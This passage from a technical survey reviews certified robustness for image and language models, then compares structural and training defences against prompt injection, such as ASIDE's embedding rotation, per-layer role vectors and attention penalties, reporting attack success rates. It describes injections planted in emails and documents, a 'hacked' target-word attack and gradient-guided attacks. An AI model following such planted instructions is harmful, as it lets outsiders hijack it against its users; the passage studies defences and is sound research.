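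The argument doesn't extend to regression, where the size of the output matters and Béthune and colleagues accept that expressive power is lost. Language models fall partly into this category because the sizes of their scores affect the token probabilities. Suppose a model's two leading tokens have scores of 10 and 0, which makes the first almost certain. Dividing the scores by 1,000 keeps the same token on top but gives the two nearly equal probabilities. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 before computing the probabilities would restore both the original confidence and the original sensitivity. Later layers inside the model also depend on the sizes of the numbers they receive, so nobody can freely rescale a single sublayer.

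### Can accuracy and robustness conflict?

On some data, no network can be both accurate and robust, even if it can represent any boundary. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed such a case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each example belongs to class 1 or class −1. Its first feature equals the class 95 percent of the time and is reversed otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number with a mean shifted slightly towards the class. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03, their average identifies the class more than 99 percent of the time.

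An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse that lean. An attacked class 1 example then usually has a first feature of 1 and weak features that point to class −1. Unattacked class −1 examples look exactly like this in the 5 percent of cases where their first feature is wrong. A classifier that is 99 percent accurate must correctly answer −1 for at least four fifths of those rare examples, so it also answers −1, incorrectly, for at least four fifths of the attacked class 1 examples. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack.

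No architecture or amount of data can avoid this trade-off. But the attack arguably changes the right answer, because after it the thousands of weak features are much stronger evidence for class −1 than the first feature is for class 1. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues on similar grounds that the altered inputs aren't proper adversarial examples under its definition, though it accepts that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

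Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether real images are like this. In four datasets, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
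|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the attack size, and Yang and colleagues prove that this is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Their classifier picks the class with the member closest to the input. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The distances that the classifier compares are also 1-Lipschitz, so a classifier with bounded sensitivity can be both accurate and robust on these datasets.

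The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the classes overlap, so no gap separates them. Given Yang and colleagues' measurements, such overlap is unlikely to explain why robust networks lose accuracy on these datasets.

But their classifier can only be built from every possible image of each class, so it shows what is possible but not how to learn it. In practice, the trade-off remained large. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was 93.8 percent accurate on test images and 0 percent accurate under attack. The most robust network in their main comparison, which they trained with a variant of adversarial training, scored 84.5 percent on test images and 48.6 percent under attack.

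The results on training images suggest that the cause is poor generalisation. Under attack, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93 percent of its training images but only 43.5 percent of its test images. It could therefore represent a robust boundary, at least around the images it had seen. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, the most robust network's accuracy rose to 84.7 percent on clean images and 52.3 percent under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' later gains from synthetic images also fit this explanation.

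The distances between real images don't determine the correct labels for images between them. Bartoldson and colleagues' study showed this when people disagreed with some of its labels.

### Nearby texts can have opposite meanings

Text lacks the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues found between images of different classes. "The transfer is now approved" and "The transfer is not approved" differ by one word. If they need different labels, a classifier that gets both right can't be certified against one-word swaps for either. A better network or more training data won't remove this conflict between accuracy and robustness.

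Measuring distance between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, doesn't solve the problem. A model learns these vectors from context, so words that occur in similar sentences, such as "approve" and "reject", can have vectors that are close together. A harmful request and the same request in cipher can be far apart.

A certified radius in embedding space may also cover no real text except the original input. Suppose the nearest token to "approve" is at a distance of 1. A radius of 0.7 around it contains no other token that a user could type. A radius of 1.5 covers some swaps, but if "reject" is at a distance of 1.2, the certificate guarantees that the model makes the same decision for both words.

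Brau and colleagues note that text needs its own measure of distance, and researchers have built Lipschitz text classifiers with certificates measured in edits. These certificates cover texts that an attacker can write, such as a request with two letters changed. However, "now" and "not" are still only one edit apart despite their different meanings, and a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request is too many edits away for a small certificate to cover.

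## Does the cost shrink as models grow?

Limiting sensitivity reduces accuracy less in wider image classifiers, but each doubling in size recovers only two or three points, and larger networks also need more training images. There is less evidence on language models. Newhouse and colleagues' transformer lost almost half its accuracy on internet text under a tight limit. They trained it at only one size, so their results don't show whether a larger one would lose less.

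### Why a larger network might be smoother

There is a theoretical reason to expect size to help. By a classical rule of thumb, a model needs about as many adjustable numbers as it has data points to fit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more. Their law of robustness concerns a network with p parameters that fits n data points, each made of d numbers, so closely that it must have memorised some of the noise in the labels. The Lipschitz constant of any such network is at least about

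√(nd/p)

leaving out constants and logarithmic terms. Suppose there are 10,000 points with 100 numbers each. A network with 10,000 parameters may be able to fit them, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 10. With 40,000 parameters the minimum falls to 5, and with a million it falls to 1, which allows much larger certificates.

The proof compares how many functions a network can represent with how unlikely each one is to fit. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere. On such a sphere, a function that changes slowly stays close to its average almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. A smooth function can therefore be near +1 on much of the sphere or near −1 on much of it, but not both. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²).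 A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. Unless p is at least about nd/L², that is too few for any of them to have a realistic chance of fitting. Rearranging this condition gives the formula.

The law sets a minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit. Extra parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may not produce one. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid this requirement, because the compressed network still has too few parameters.

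The result also depends on its assumptions. If the labels contain no noise, a small and smooth function may fit them perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that a developer could avoid the requirement by stopping training before the network starts to memorise noise. The factor d comes from the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and proves a minimum of only about √(n/p) for arbitrary data. In the example, the network with 10,000 parameters would have a minimum of 1 instead of 10. The original theorem also measures fit by squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended such laws to common classification losses.

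Bubeck and Sellke tried the formula on real datasets, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, but the pixels are far from independent, so they guessed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With that guess, the formula requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy on MNIST had jumped from about 10 percent to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about three million. The prediction is rough, but it is closer than the tens of thousands given by the classical rule. For ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

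The law may have little to do with how developers train large language models, because the theorem covers only models that fit the noise in their training data. Next-token prediction has a lot of noise, since many words could follow "The weather was". But a large model usually sees most of its training text only once or a few times, and it can't memorise which word came next in every passage.

### Image networks with billions of weights

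In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with up to two billion weights and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had fewer than 100 million weights, partly because keeping their matrices orthogonal took a lot of computation. LipNeXt's optimiser approximates each step along the surface of orthogonal matrices with a few matrix multiplications. It also works in 16-bit arithmetic, which modern processors handle quickly. The version with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass over ImageNet, while BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million weights, took 10.5 minutes on the same machine.

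Brau and colleagues note that the low precision makes the Lipschitz constant depend on rounding errors throughout the software, so inaccurate arithmetic can make the certificates unsound.

The table compares LipNeXt on ImageNet with two earlier networks of bounded sensitivity, BRONet and LiResNet. The certified column gives certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

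| Network | Weights | Extra generated images | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt holds the record, but model size accounts for less of its record than it appears to. A BRONet trained with extra images from an image generator certified slightly more photographs than a LipNeXt twelve times its size trained without them. The largest LipNeXt beat that BRONet by only half a percentage point.

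Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 1. The two-billion-weight version was 41.0 percent accurate and certified 22.4 percent of images, compared with 18.8 and 14.2 percent for LiResNet. A radius of 1 still allows only a small change. An attacker who spread it evenly over an image of 150,000 numbers could move each number by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

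Unconstrained networks have reached about 90 percent accuracy on ImageNet, some after training on many more images, so the gap is about 33 points at the smaller radius and almost 50 at the larger one. The bound explains only part of this gap, because the training loss matters too. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) showed that a single 1-Lipschitz architecture could reach 93.2 percent ordinary accuracy or 61.7 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the training loss.

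### Wider or deeper?

Hu and colleagues also varied LipNeXt's width (how many numbers represent each position in the image) and its depth separately. They used a radius of 1 and, to save computation, only 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The networks in each row of the table have about the same number of weights. The wide networks have 32 layers, and the deep ones have a width of 2,048.

| Weights | Width, at 32 layers | Accuracy | Certified | Layers, at width 2,048 | Accuracy | Certified |
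|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Widening the network from 256 million weights to a billion raised certified accuracy by 3.8 points. Adding the same number of weights as extra layers raised it by 0.6 points, and the last doubling of depth didn't help. With the total fixed at a billion weights, 32 layers worked best, and networks with 8 or 128 layers had certified accuracy about one point lower.

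The gains from added width are slow but show no sign of levelling off in this range. Each doubling of the number of weights added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 30 to 60 percent would take about 17 more doublings, or some 10¹⁴ weights. A trend over four doublings is weak evidence about the next 17, but it suggests that size alone won't close the gap.

### Larger networks need more data

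On a small dataset, a larger constrained network can become less robust. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.5 to 85.0 percent, but the share of images certified at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. The larger network had learned wide margins for its training images that didn't carry over to new ones. Adding generated images to the training data fixed the problem. The 256-million-weight network then certified 54.9 percent at that radius, and a 512-million-weight network certified 55.8 percent, with 92.7 percent accuracy on unaltered images.

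To isolate the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, increasing the number of passes in proportion to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. If the rate held, raising certified accuracy from 62 to 82 percent would take four more doublings, or 800,000 images instead of CIFAR-10's 50,000. The rate must eventually fall, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, and on the easier MNIST dataset the gains from more data had already levelled off.

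The networks were large enough for the data they had. After 3,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, a simple 1-Lipschitz network certified almost all of them at a radius of 1, but it did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity isn't the current bottleneck, though they expect larger networks to become useful once there is much more data. LipNeXt's results are consistent with this. Extra width kept helping on ImageNet, which has over a million images, but made some results worse on CIFAR-10.

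Prach and Lampert also constructed a problem that shows why robustness can need so much more data than accuracy. In one version, every example has 16 large features, each +1 or −1, and a tiny 17th feature whose sign gives the class. The 16 large features also determine the class, but only through an arbitrary table with 65,536 entries. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use the table. A training set of 1,000 examples contains at most 1,000 of the entries, and the classifier can do no better than chance on the rest. Averaged over all possible tables, its accuracy under attack is below 51 percent. A large enough network could store the full table and be perfectly robust, but the missing entries can't be learned from the training data.

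Real photographs share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert broke the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 patterns, ordered by how strongly they vary from image to image. After they removed the 512 strongest, only about 2 percent of the variation remained, but an ordinary network classified 85 percent of test images correctly. A robust classifier can't rely on patterns so faint that a small attack could erase them. An ordinary network given only the 16 strongest patterns classified just 43 percent of test images correctly, so the strongest patterns are little use on their own. Most of what a robust classifier can learn from must lie in between. When Prach and Lampert removed the patterns in between and kept the top 16 and the faint ones, ordinary accuracy was 86 percent and robust accuracy only 35 percent.

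### Language models with an enforced bound

LipNeXt got so large partly by avoiding attention. It moves information across the image by shifting some of the numbers at each position to a neighbouring one, which can't magnify a change. This design may not suit language models, which have to find relevant words anywhere in the text, so LipNeXt's results are weak evidence about constrained transformers.

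Newhouse and colleagues kept attention but rescaled its scores, removed normalisation, and capped the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. Their smallest language model had two million parameters in three layers and learned to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it reached 60 percent accuracy and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline with twice as many layers. This shows that a tight bound is compatible with good predictions on an easy task, but not that the bound improved the model, because the baseline used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned.

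The larger model had 145 million parameters and was trained on internet text. The table shows its results under different limits on the spectral norm of its weight matrices (rescaled for their dimensions). The baseline comes from a public contest to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible.

| Limit on weight matrices | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
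|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (contest baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

With a bound of 10, the model's loss was 5.05, equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens. The baseline's loss was equivalent to choosing among about 27.

Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much text. The extra text is a smaller drawback than it seems, because contestants had tuned the baseline heavily for speed. An older version of the same model, without those refinements, needed 8.9 billion tokens to reach the same loss. The weight limits also helped stabilise training, which broke down when Newhouse and colleagues removed both the limits and the normalisation.

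### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

Each of the model's 24 residual connections keeps 23/24 of the incoming vector and adds 1/24 of the component's output. If the component can magnify a change by a factor of K, the bound is multiplied by

(23 + K)/24

When every weight matrix has a limit of 1, K and this factor are both 1, so the bound stays the same however many layers the model has. Most of the final value of 10 comes from a last step that multiplies the output scores by 8.

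With a limit of 16, a feed-forward sublayer has two matrices that can each stretch a vector by a factor of up to 16, so K can be as high as 256 and the factor is 11.6. Twelve such sublayers multiply the bound by about 10¹³. The other 250 or so zeros come from attention, whose bound rises with the square of the length of the token vectors. Without normalisation to reset that length between layers, the calculation has to allow for the vectors growing by the largest possible factor at every step, until they are billions of times longer than at the start. Each new layer adds more zeros than the one before, so doubling the depth would more than double the exponent.

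Activations grew far less than this in practice. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation anywhere in the model was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's largest. The true Lipschitz constant is probably far below 10²⁶⁴. But small activations don't show that a model is insensitive, because an activation can stay between −160 and 160 and still jump when the input changes slightly. Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on small CIFAR-10 networks, so their results don't show whether the constrained language model is any harder to fool than the baseline.

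Even the bound of 10 is too loose to certify robustness to a swapped token. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by the typical size of its entries, which is 1 for every token's starting vector. Two unrelated tokens are then about 1.4 apart, so the bound allows a swap to move the output scores by up to 14. The scores have a typical size of at most about 8, so the bound allows almost any change in them.

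We can't tell from the two language models whether the loss of accuracy shrinks with size, because they differ in their data, their depth and what they predict. A better test would hold the bound at 10 and train progressively wider models on the same text, as Hu and colleagues did with images. Width doesn't enter the calculation above, so a wider model could keep the same bound. If accuracy rose steadily from 21 percent, the model's small size would be partly responsible for the low score, but if accuracy didn't rise, the bound would be too tight for the task.

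Developers of much larger models have adopted weaker constraints to keep training stable. Newhouse and colleagues cite Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model from Moonshot AI. Its optimiser limits the weights that produce attention scores, because those scores can otherwise grow until training becomes unstable. This limit doesn't usefully bound the model's overall sensitivity. Brau and colleagues likewise judge that Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stable training than to certification.

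### An optimiser that borrows the idea

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a "Lipschitz-Optimizer" helps a three-billion-parameter language model learn faster. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on "impossible languages", which are English texts altered by rules no human language follows, such as reversing every sentence. After each ordinary update, their optimiser shrinks the weights slightly, caps each matrix's spectral norm and pulls the weights back towards their starting values.

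They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, so lower is better. The last column comes from another experiment in the same paper, where they trained the same model on the same kinds of altered text with an ordinary optimiser.

| Alteration | Ordinary optimiser | Lipschitz-based optimiser | Ordinary optimiser, other experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
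| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | 7.37 | 6.97 | 6.01 |
| Words shuffled at random | 9.38 | 9.02 | 8.44 |
| Part of each sentence reversed | 5.47 | 5.11 | 4.49 |
| Whole sentence reversed | 5.07 | 4.81 | 4.18 |
| Verb marker moved four tokens | 5.35 | 5.02 | 4.49 |
| Verb marker moved four words | 6.11 | 5.73 | 5.07 |

The new optimiser lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 percent, and Jia and colleagues say that it reached in 200 steps what took the ordinary one 500. But ordinary training in the other experiment did better than the new optimiser on all six alterations. The most likely explanation is that those runs were longer. If so, the optimiser speeds up the early part of fine-tuning, but the results don't show that it produces a better final model.

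Jia and colleagues also say that the model did better on some altered languages than on natural English. With the new optimiser, its perplexity was 4.81 on fully reversed text, compared with 5.00 on unreversed text. But they trained only the altered versions with the new optimiser, so the comparison favours those versions.

The results also don't show that limiting sensitivity caused the improvement. Pulling weights back towards their pretrained values could by itself improve fine-tuning, and Jia and colleagues don't test the parts of the optimiser separately. The network keeps its standard attention, so capping the matrices doesn't give the whole model a Lipschitz bound. Jia and colleagues didn't attack the fine-tuned models either. The experiment does suggest that capping the weight matrices of a three-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning, at least at the level they chose, doesn't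 make it worse at predicting text.

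## Which helps language models more when structure and training are tested on the same attacks?

Cooper and colleagues changed several things about their network at once, so nobody can tell how much of its robustness came from monotonicity. Prompt injection researchers have run better-controlled experiments. They train the same pretrained model on the same data with and without a structural change, then attack both versions in the same way. The change marks which tokens are instructions and which are data, without restricting the network's weights or its sensitivity.

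In these experiments, training provides almost all the protection against attacks that resemble the training examples. Structure matters more against unfamiliar attacks and attackers who use gradients, and it can reduce how much usefulness the model loses from training.

### A rotation that marks data

An email assistant's software knows that the user typed the request and that the emails came from outside. An ordinary model receives little of that information, because a token has the same embedding (its starting vector) wherever it appears. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token two embeddings. In an instruction, the token keeps its usual vector. In data, the software rotates that vector by 90 degrees, one pair of numbers at a time:

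(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

If the embedding of "delete" is (3, 1), the network receives (3, 1) when the word appears in the user's request and (−1, 3) when it appears in an email. Both vectors have length √10, and they are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The same rotation applies to every data token, so two words that are close as instructions are equally close as data, and the network can reuse much of what it learned in pretraining. An attacker can write anything in the email but can't stop the software from rotating its embeddings.

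The change adds no weights and doesn't restrict the values that existing weights can take. If the software labels every token as an instruction, the network can compute exactly what it could before. When both labels are in use, the network receives each token's role as well as its identity, whereas an ordinary network receives only the identity. A later layer that needs the original vector of a data token can learn to rotate it back, though this uses some of the network's capacity. The change therefore avoids the loss of expressive power that comes with non-negative weights or a small Lipschitz constant.

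That freedom also means the rotation offers no guarantee, since training could teach the network to undo it and follow instructions in the data anyway. Zverev and colleagues checked for this by comparing the internal vectors of rotated and ordinary models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity rose from about 0 at the start to 0.8 at layer 8, then fell to about 0.7 by the last layer, so the network had partly undone the rotation. They also trained one model, Qwen3 8B, with eight different angles, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

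### The same training with and without the rotation

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of each of six pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no attacks. The ordinary version used special tokens to mark the instructions and data, plus a written explanation in the prompt. Another version added a learned vector to every data token, a design from *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024). The ASIDE version used the rotation. All three versions had the same data, number of epochs and search over training settings.

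The main test, SEP, has 9,160 tasks, each with an unrelated extra instruction placed either among the instructions or in the data. Utility is the share of extra instructions that the model follows when they are among the instructions. Separation is the share of those same instructions that it ignores when they are in the data.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, learned vector | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, ordinary | Utility, ASIDE |
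|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

The rotation also improved separation on the other two models, but utility fell from 70.3 to 63.0 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0 to 25.3 percent on Mistral 7B. Mistral had the largest gain in separation, 44 points, but that score is calculated only from the quarter of extra instructions that the model still followed. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop in utility to a brittle measure, because the model's score rose slightly on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older model.

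On AlpacaEval, where a judge scores the answers, ASIDE's rotation averaged only about half a point less than ordinary fine-tuning across all six models. The learned vector scored higher than ASIDE on every model, by 1 to 8 points.

The next table shows how often indirect injections succeeded in two tests. One hides instructions in emails, web pages and tables, and the other adds an instruction to print the word "hacked".

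| Model | Documents, ordinary | Documents, learned vector | Documents, ASIDE | "Hacked", ordinary | "Hacked", learned vector | "Hacked", ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 19.1% | 4.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 16.3% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 44.2% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.2% | 14.5% | 60.3% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
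| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 9.6% |

ASIDE had the lowest attack success rate in every row, but its gains varied widely. On the "hacked" attacks, it cut the success rate by about four fifths for Qwen3 and hardly at all for two of the Llama models. When the attacker was the user, it lowered the rate by about 9 points on two tests, 3 points on a third, and not at all on a fourth.

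Another experiment links the improvement to the rotation itself. Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and removed the rotation from the embeddings of the planted instruction only. With the same weights and text, the model followed the planted instruction almost twice as often.

All these attacks were fixed in advance, so Zverev and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the rotation. They also didn't compare the rotation with SecAlign, the best-known training-time defence against prompt injection. In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) found three faults in the software Zverev and colleagues used for TensorTrust, one of the user-attack tests.

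### Repeating the signal in every layer

The learned vector's poor result is surprising, because *Instructional Segment Embedding* reported average gains of roughly 15 to 45 percent in robust accuracy against indirect injection. Different training data probably explains the gap. Models with that design are normally trained on conflicting instructions, but Zverev and colleagues used none. A model can do well on ordinary examples without learning which text to disobey. The learned vector encodes only what the model learns in training, whereas the rotation is large from the start.

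The signal from a learned vector also fades as it passes through the network. Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With the learned vector, the probes were perfect at the first layer, but in later layers they were only about as accurate as on the ordinary model. With the rotation, they stayed more accurate throughout.

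Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, deal with this by adding the role signal again at every layer:

x′ = x + s

Here x is a token's hidden state as it enters the layer, and s is a learned vector that depends on the layer and the token's role. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and three roles, these vectors add about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005 percent of the model's size. They have to be large enough relative to the hidden states to have an effect. The defence worked poorly on Qwen2.5, whose hidden states are much larger than Llama's, until Kariyappa and Suh made the starting vectors five times larger.

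Their experiment varies both structure and training. The structural options are special tokens at the boundaries, a learned vector at the input, and learned vectors at every layer. Both training methods use examples that contain injected instructions. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right answer. Preference training also shows it the answer that obeys the injection, and makes the right answer more likely relative to that one. SecAlign combines special tokens with preference training.

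Fixed attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against every combination of structure and training. Differences appeared only with GCG, the gradient-guided search. Putting the signal in every layer gave the lowest attack success rate on all three models and with both kinds of training, often several times lower than the alternatives. Preference training also beat supervised fine-tuning in nearly every case.

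It is harder to say whether the change in structure or the change in training helped more. Signals in every layer with supervised fine-tuning did better than SecAlign's combination on all three models, which seems to favour structure. However, Kariyappa and Suh ran the attack for 50 steps on the supervised models and 200 steps on the preference-trained ones, which therefore faced a stronger attack. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between structures under the same training.

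Their results also show why success rates from separate papers can't be compared directly. They found that fixed "hacked" attacks succeeded between 0.5 and 3.8 percent of the time on undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Zverev and colleagues measured 43 percent on their ordinary version of the same model, using similar attacks and the same target word. The difference between the two set-ups is bigger than the effect of most defences.

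### Blocking attention to untrusted text

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, put the role signal into attention itself. The software labels each token as coming from the operator, the model, the user or an untrusted source. The attention score between tokens i and j becomes

qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + B(roleᵢ, roleⱼ)

The first part is the usual attention score. B is a small table of learned numbers that are strongly negative where the user's or the model's tokens attend to untrusted ones. If two tokens have equal scores, each gets half the attention. Subtracting 8 from the untrusted token's score cuts its share to about 0.03 percent. An attacker can't change the label but can look for words that raise the usual score, so a finite penalty makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

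Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the same injection examples with and without this structure. The table gives attack success rates on a test built like the training data and on PI-Attack, which uses different tasks and styles of injection.

| Model | Familiar, original model | Familiar, training only | Familiar, with structure | Unfamiliar, original model | Unfamiliar, training only | Unfamiliar, with structure |
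|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 40.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 33.8% | 13.9% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |

Training alone was enough to stop familiar attacks. It also stopped most unfamiliar ones, and adding the structure stopped nearly all the rest. The released version of SecAlign for Llama did as well as the structure on two of the three unfamiliar tests. On the third, SecAlign let through 6.9 percent of attacks and the structure let through none. That is weak evidence that the structure is better, because the test is small and 6.9 percent is probably only four attacks.

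The labels are a more serious problem. In the injection examples used for training, and in the familiar test drawn from the same set, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, while the document around it was labelled trusted. Software that could label text that precisely could already locate the attack and delete it. In practice an application would have to label the whole document as untrusted. The model would then be very hard to hijack, but it would also ignore the document, even when asked to summarise it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate retrieved text along with the attack.

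Their utility test doesn't measure that loss because its open-ended requests include no untrusted documents, but it does show a smaller one on Llama. A judge preferred the fine-tuned Llama's answers to the original model's 58.1 percent of the time without the structure and 48.8 percent with it. A gap of 9 points over 805 prompts is unlikely to be chance, although Zhang and colleagues call the versions statistically indistinguishable. On Mistral, the structure raised the figure from 28.0 to 42.7 percent.

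### SecAlign's objective on the same data

Penman reports the broadest comparison on a single set of training examples. Its defence freezes Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model, and trains small networks that adjust the hidden states of marked tokens at every layer except the first. Unmarked tokens pass through the original model without these adjustments. For training examples that contain an attack, the target is the answer the frozen model would have given without the planted instruction.

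Penman then trained several alternatives on the same examples. Some used LoRA, a common method that adds a small trainable correction to the model's weight matrices and so affects every token. One combined LoRA with SecAlign's preference objective. Another added a fixed learned vector to the marked tokens at each layer, much like Kariyappa and Suh's design but with the model frozen. The last column shows how often attacks written by players of an online game got the model to grant access without the right code.

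| Defence | What it changes | Separation | Utility | Hijacking success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| LoRA, special tokens | Weights for all tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| LoRA, text delimiters | Weights for all tokens | 97.4% | 80.3% | 12.2% |
| LoRA, no marker | Weights for all tokens | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| LoRA, SecAlign's objective | Weights for all tokens | 95.4% | 14.7% | 26.2% |
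| Fixed vectors | Marked tokens | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Small networks | Marked tokens | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

Every trained version ignored instructions planted in the data, even the one with no marker. The versions differed mainly in utility. The LoRA models had also learned to ignore many extra instructions from the user, a problem that the designs acting only on marked tokens avoided. Most of that advantage comes from applying the change only to marked tokens, since even fixed vectors kept the model's utility. Against hijacking, the best LoRA model came within about a point of the small networks.

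The comparison is fair to LoRA, because Penman reported each LoRA model at the point in training where its utility was highest. It is less fair to SecAlign, because the 14.7 percent comes from applying SecAlign's objective to somebody else's data, and only to the attacked examples. Meta-SecAlign, a version released by SecAlign's developers for Llama 3.1 8B, had a utility of 78.7 percent, compared with 89.3 percent for Penman's design on the same model. Meta-SecAlign let through 43 percent of hijacking attempts and Penman's design 4.4 percent, but the two differed in training data as well as structure, so the gap can't be attributed to structure alone.

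### Certificates for typing errors

None of these designs comes with a proof of robustness. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) provides one, but for text classifiers much smaller than a language model. It measures an attack by how many characters the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Turning "cat" into "cart" counts as one edit, although it shifts every later character along by one place.

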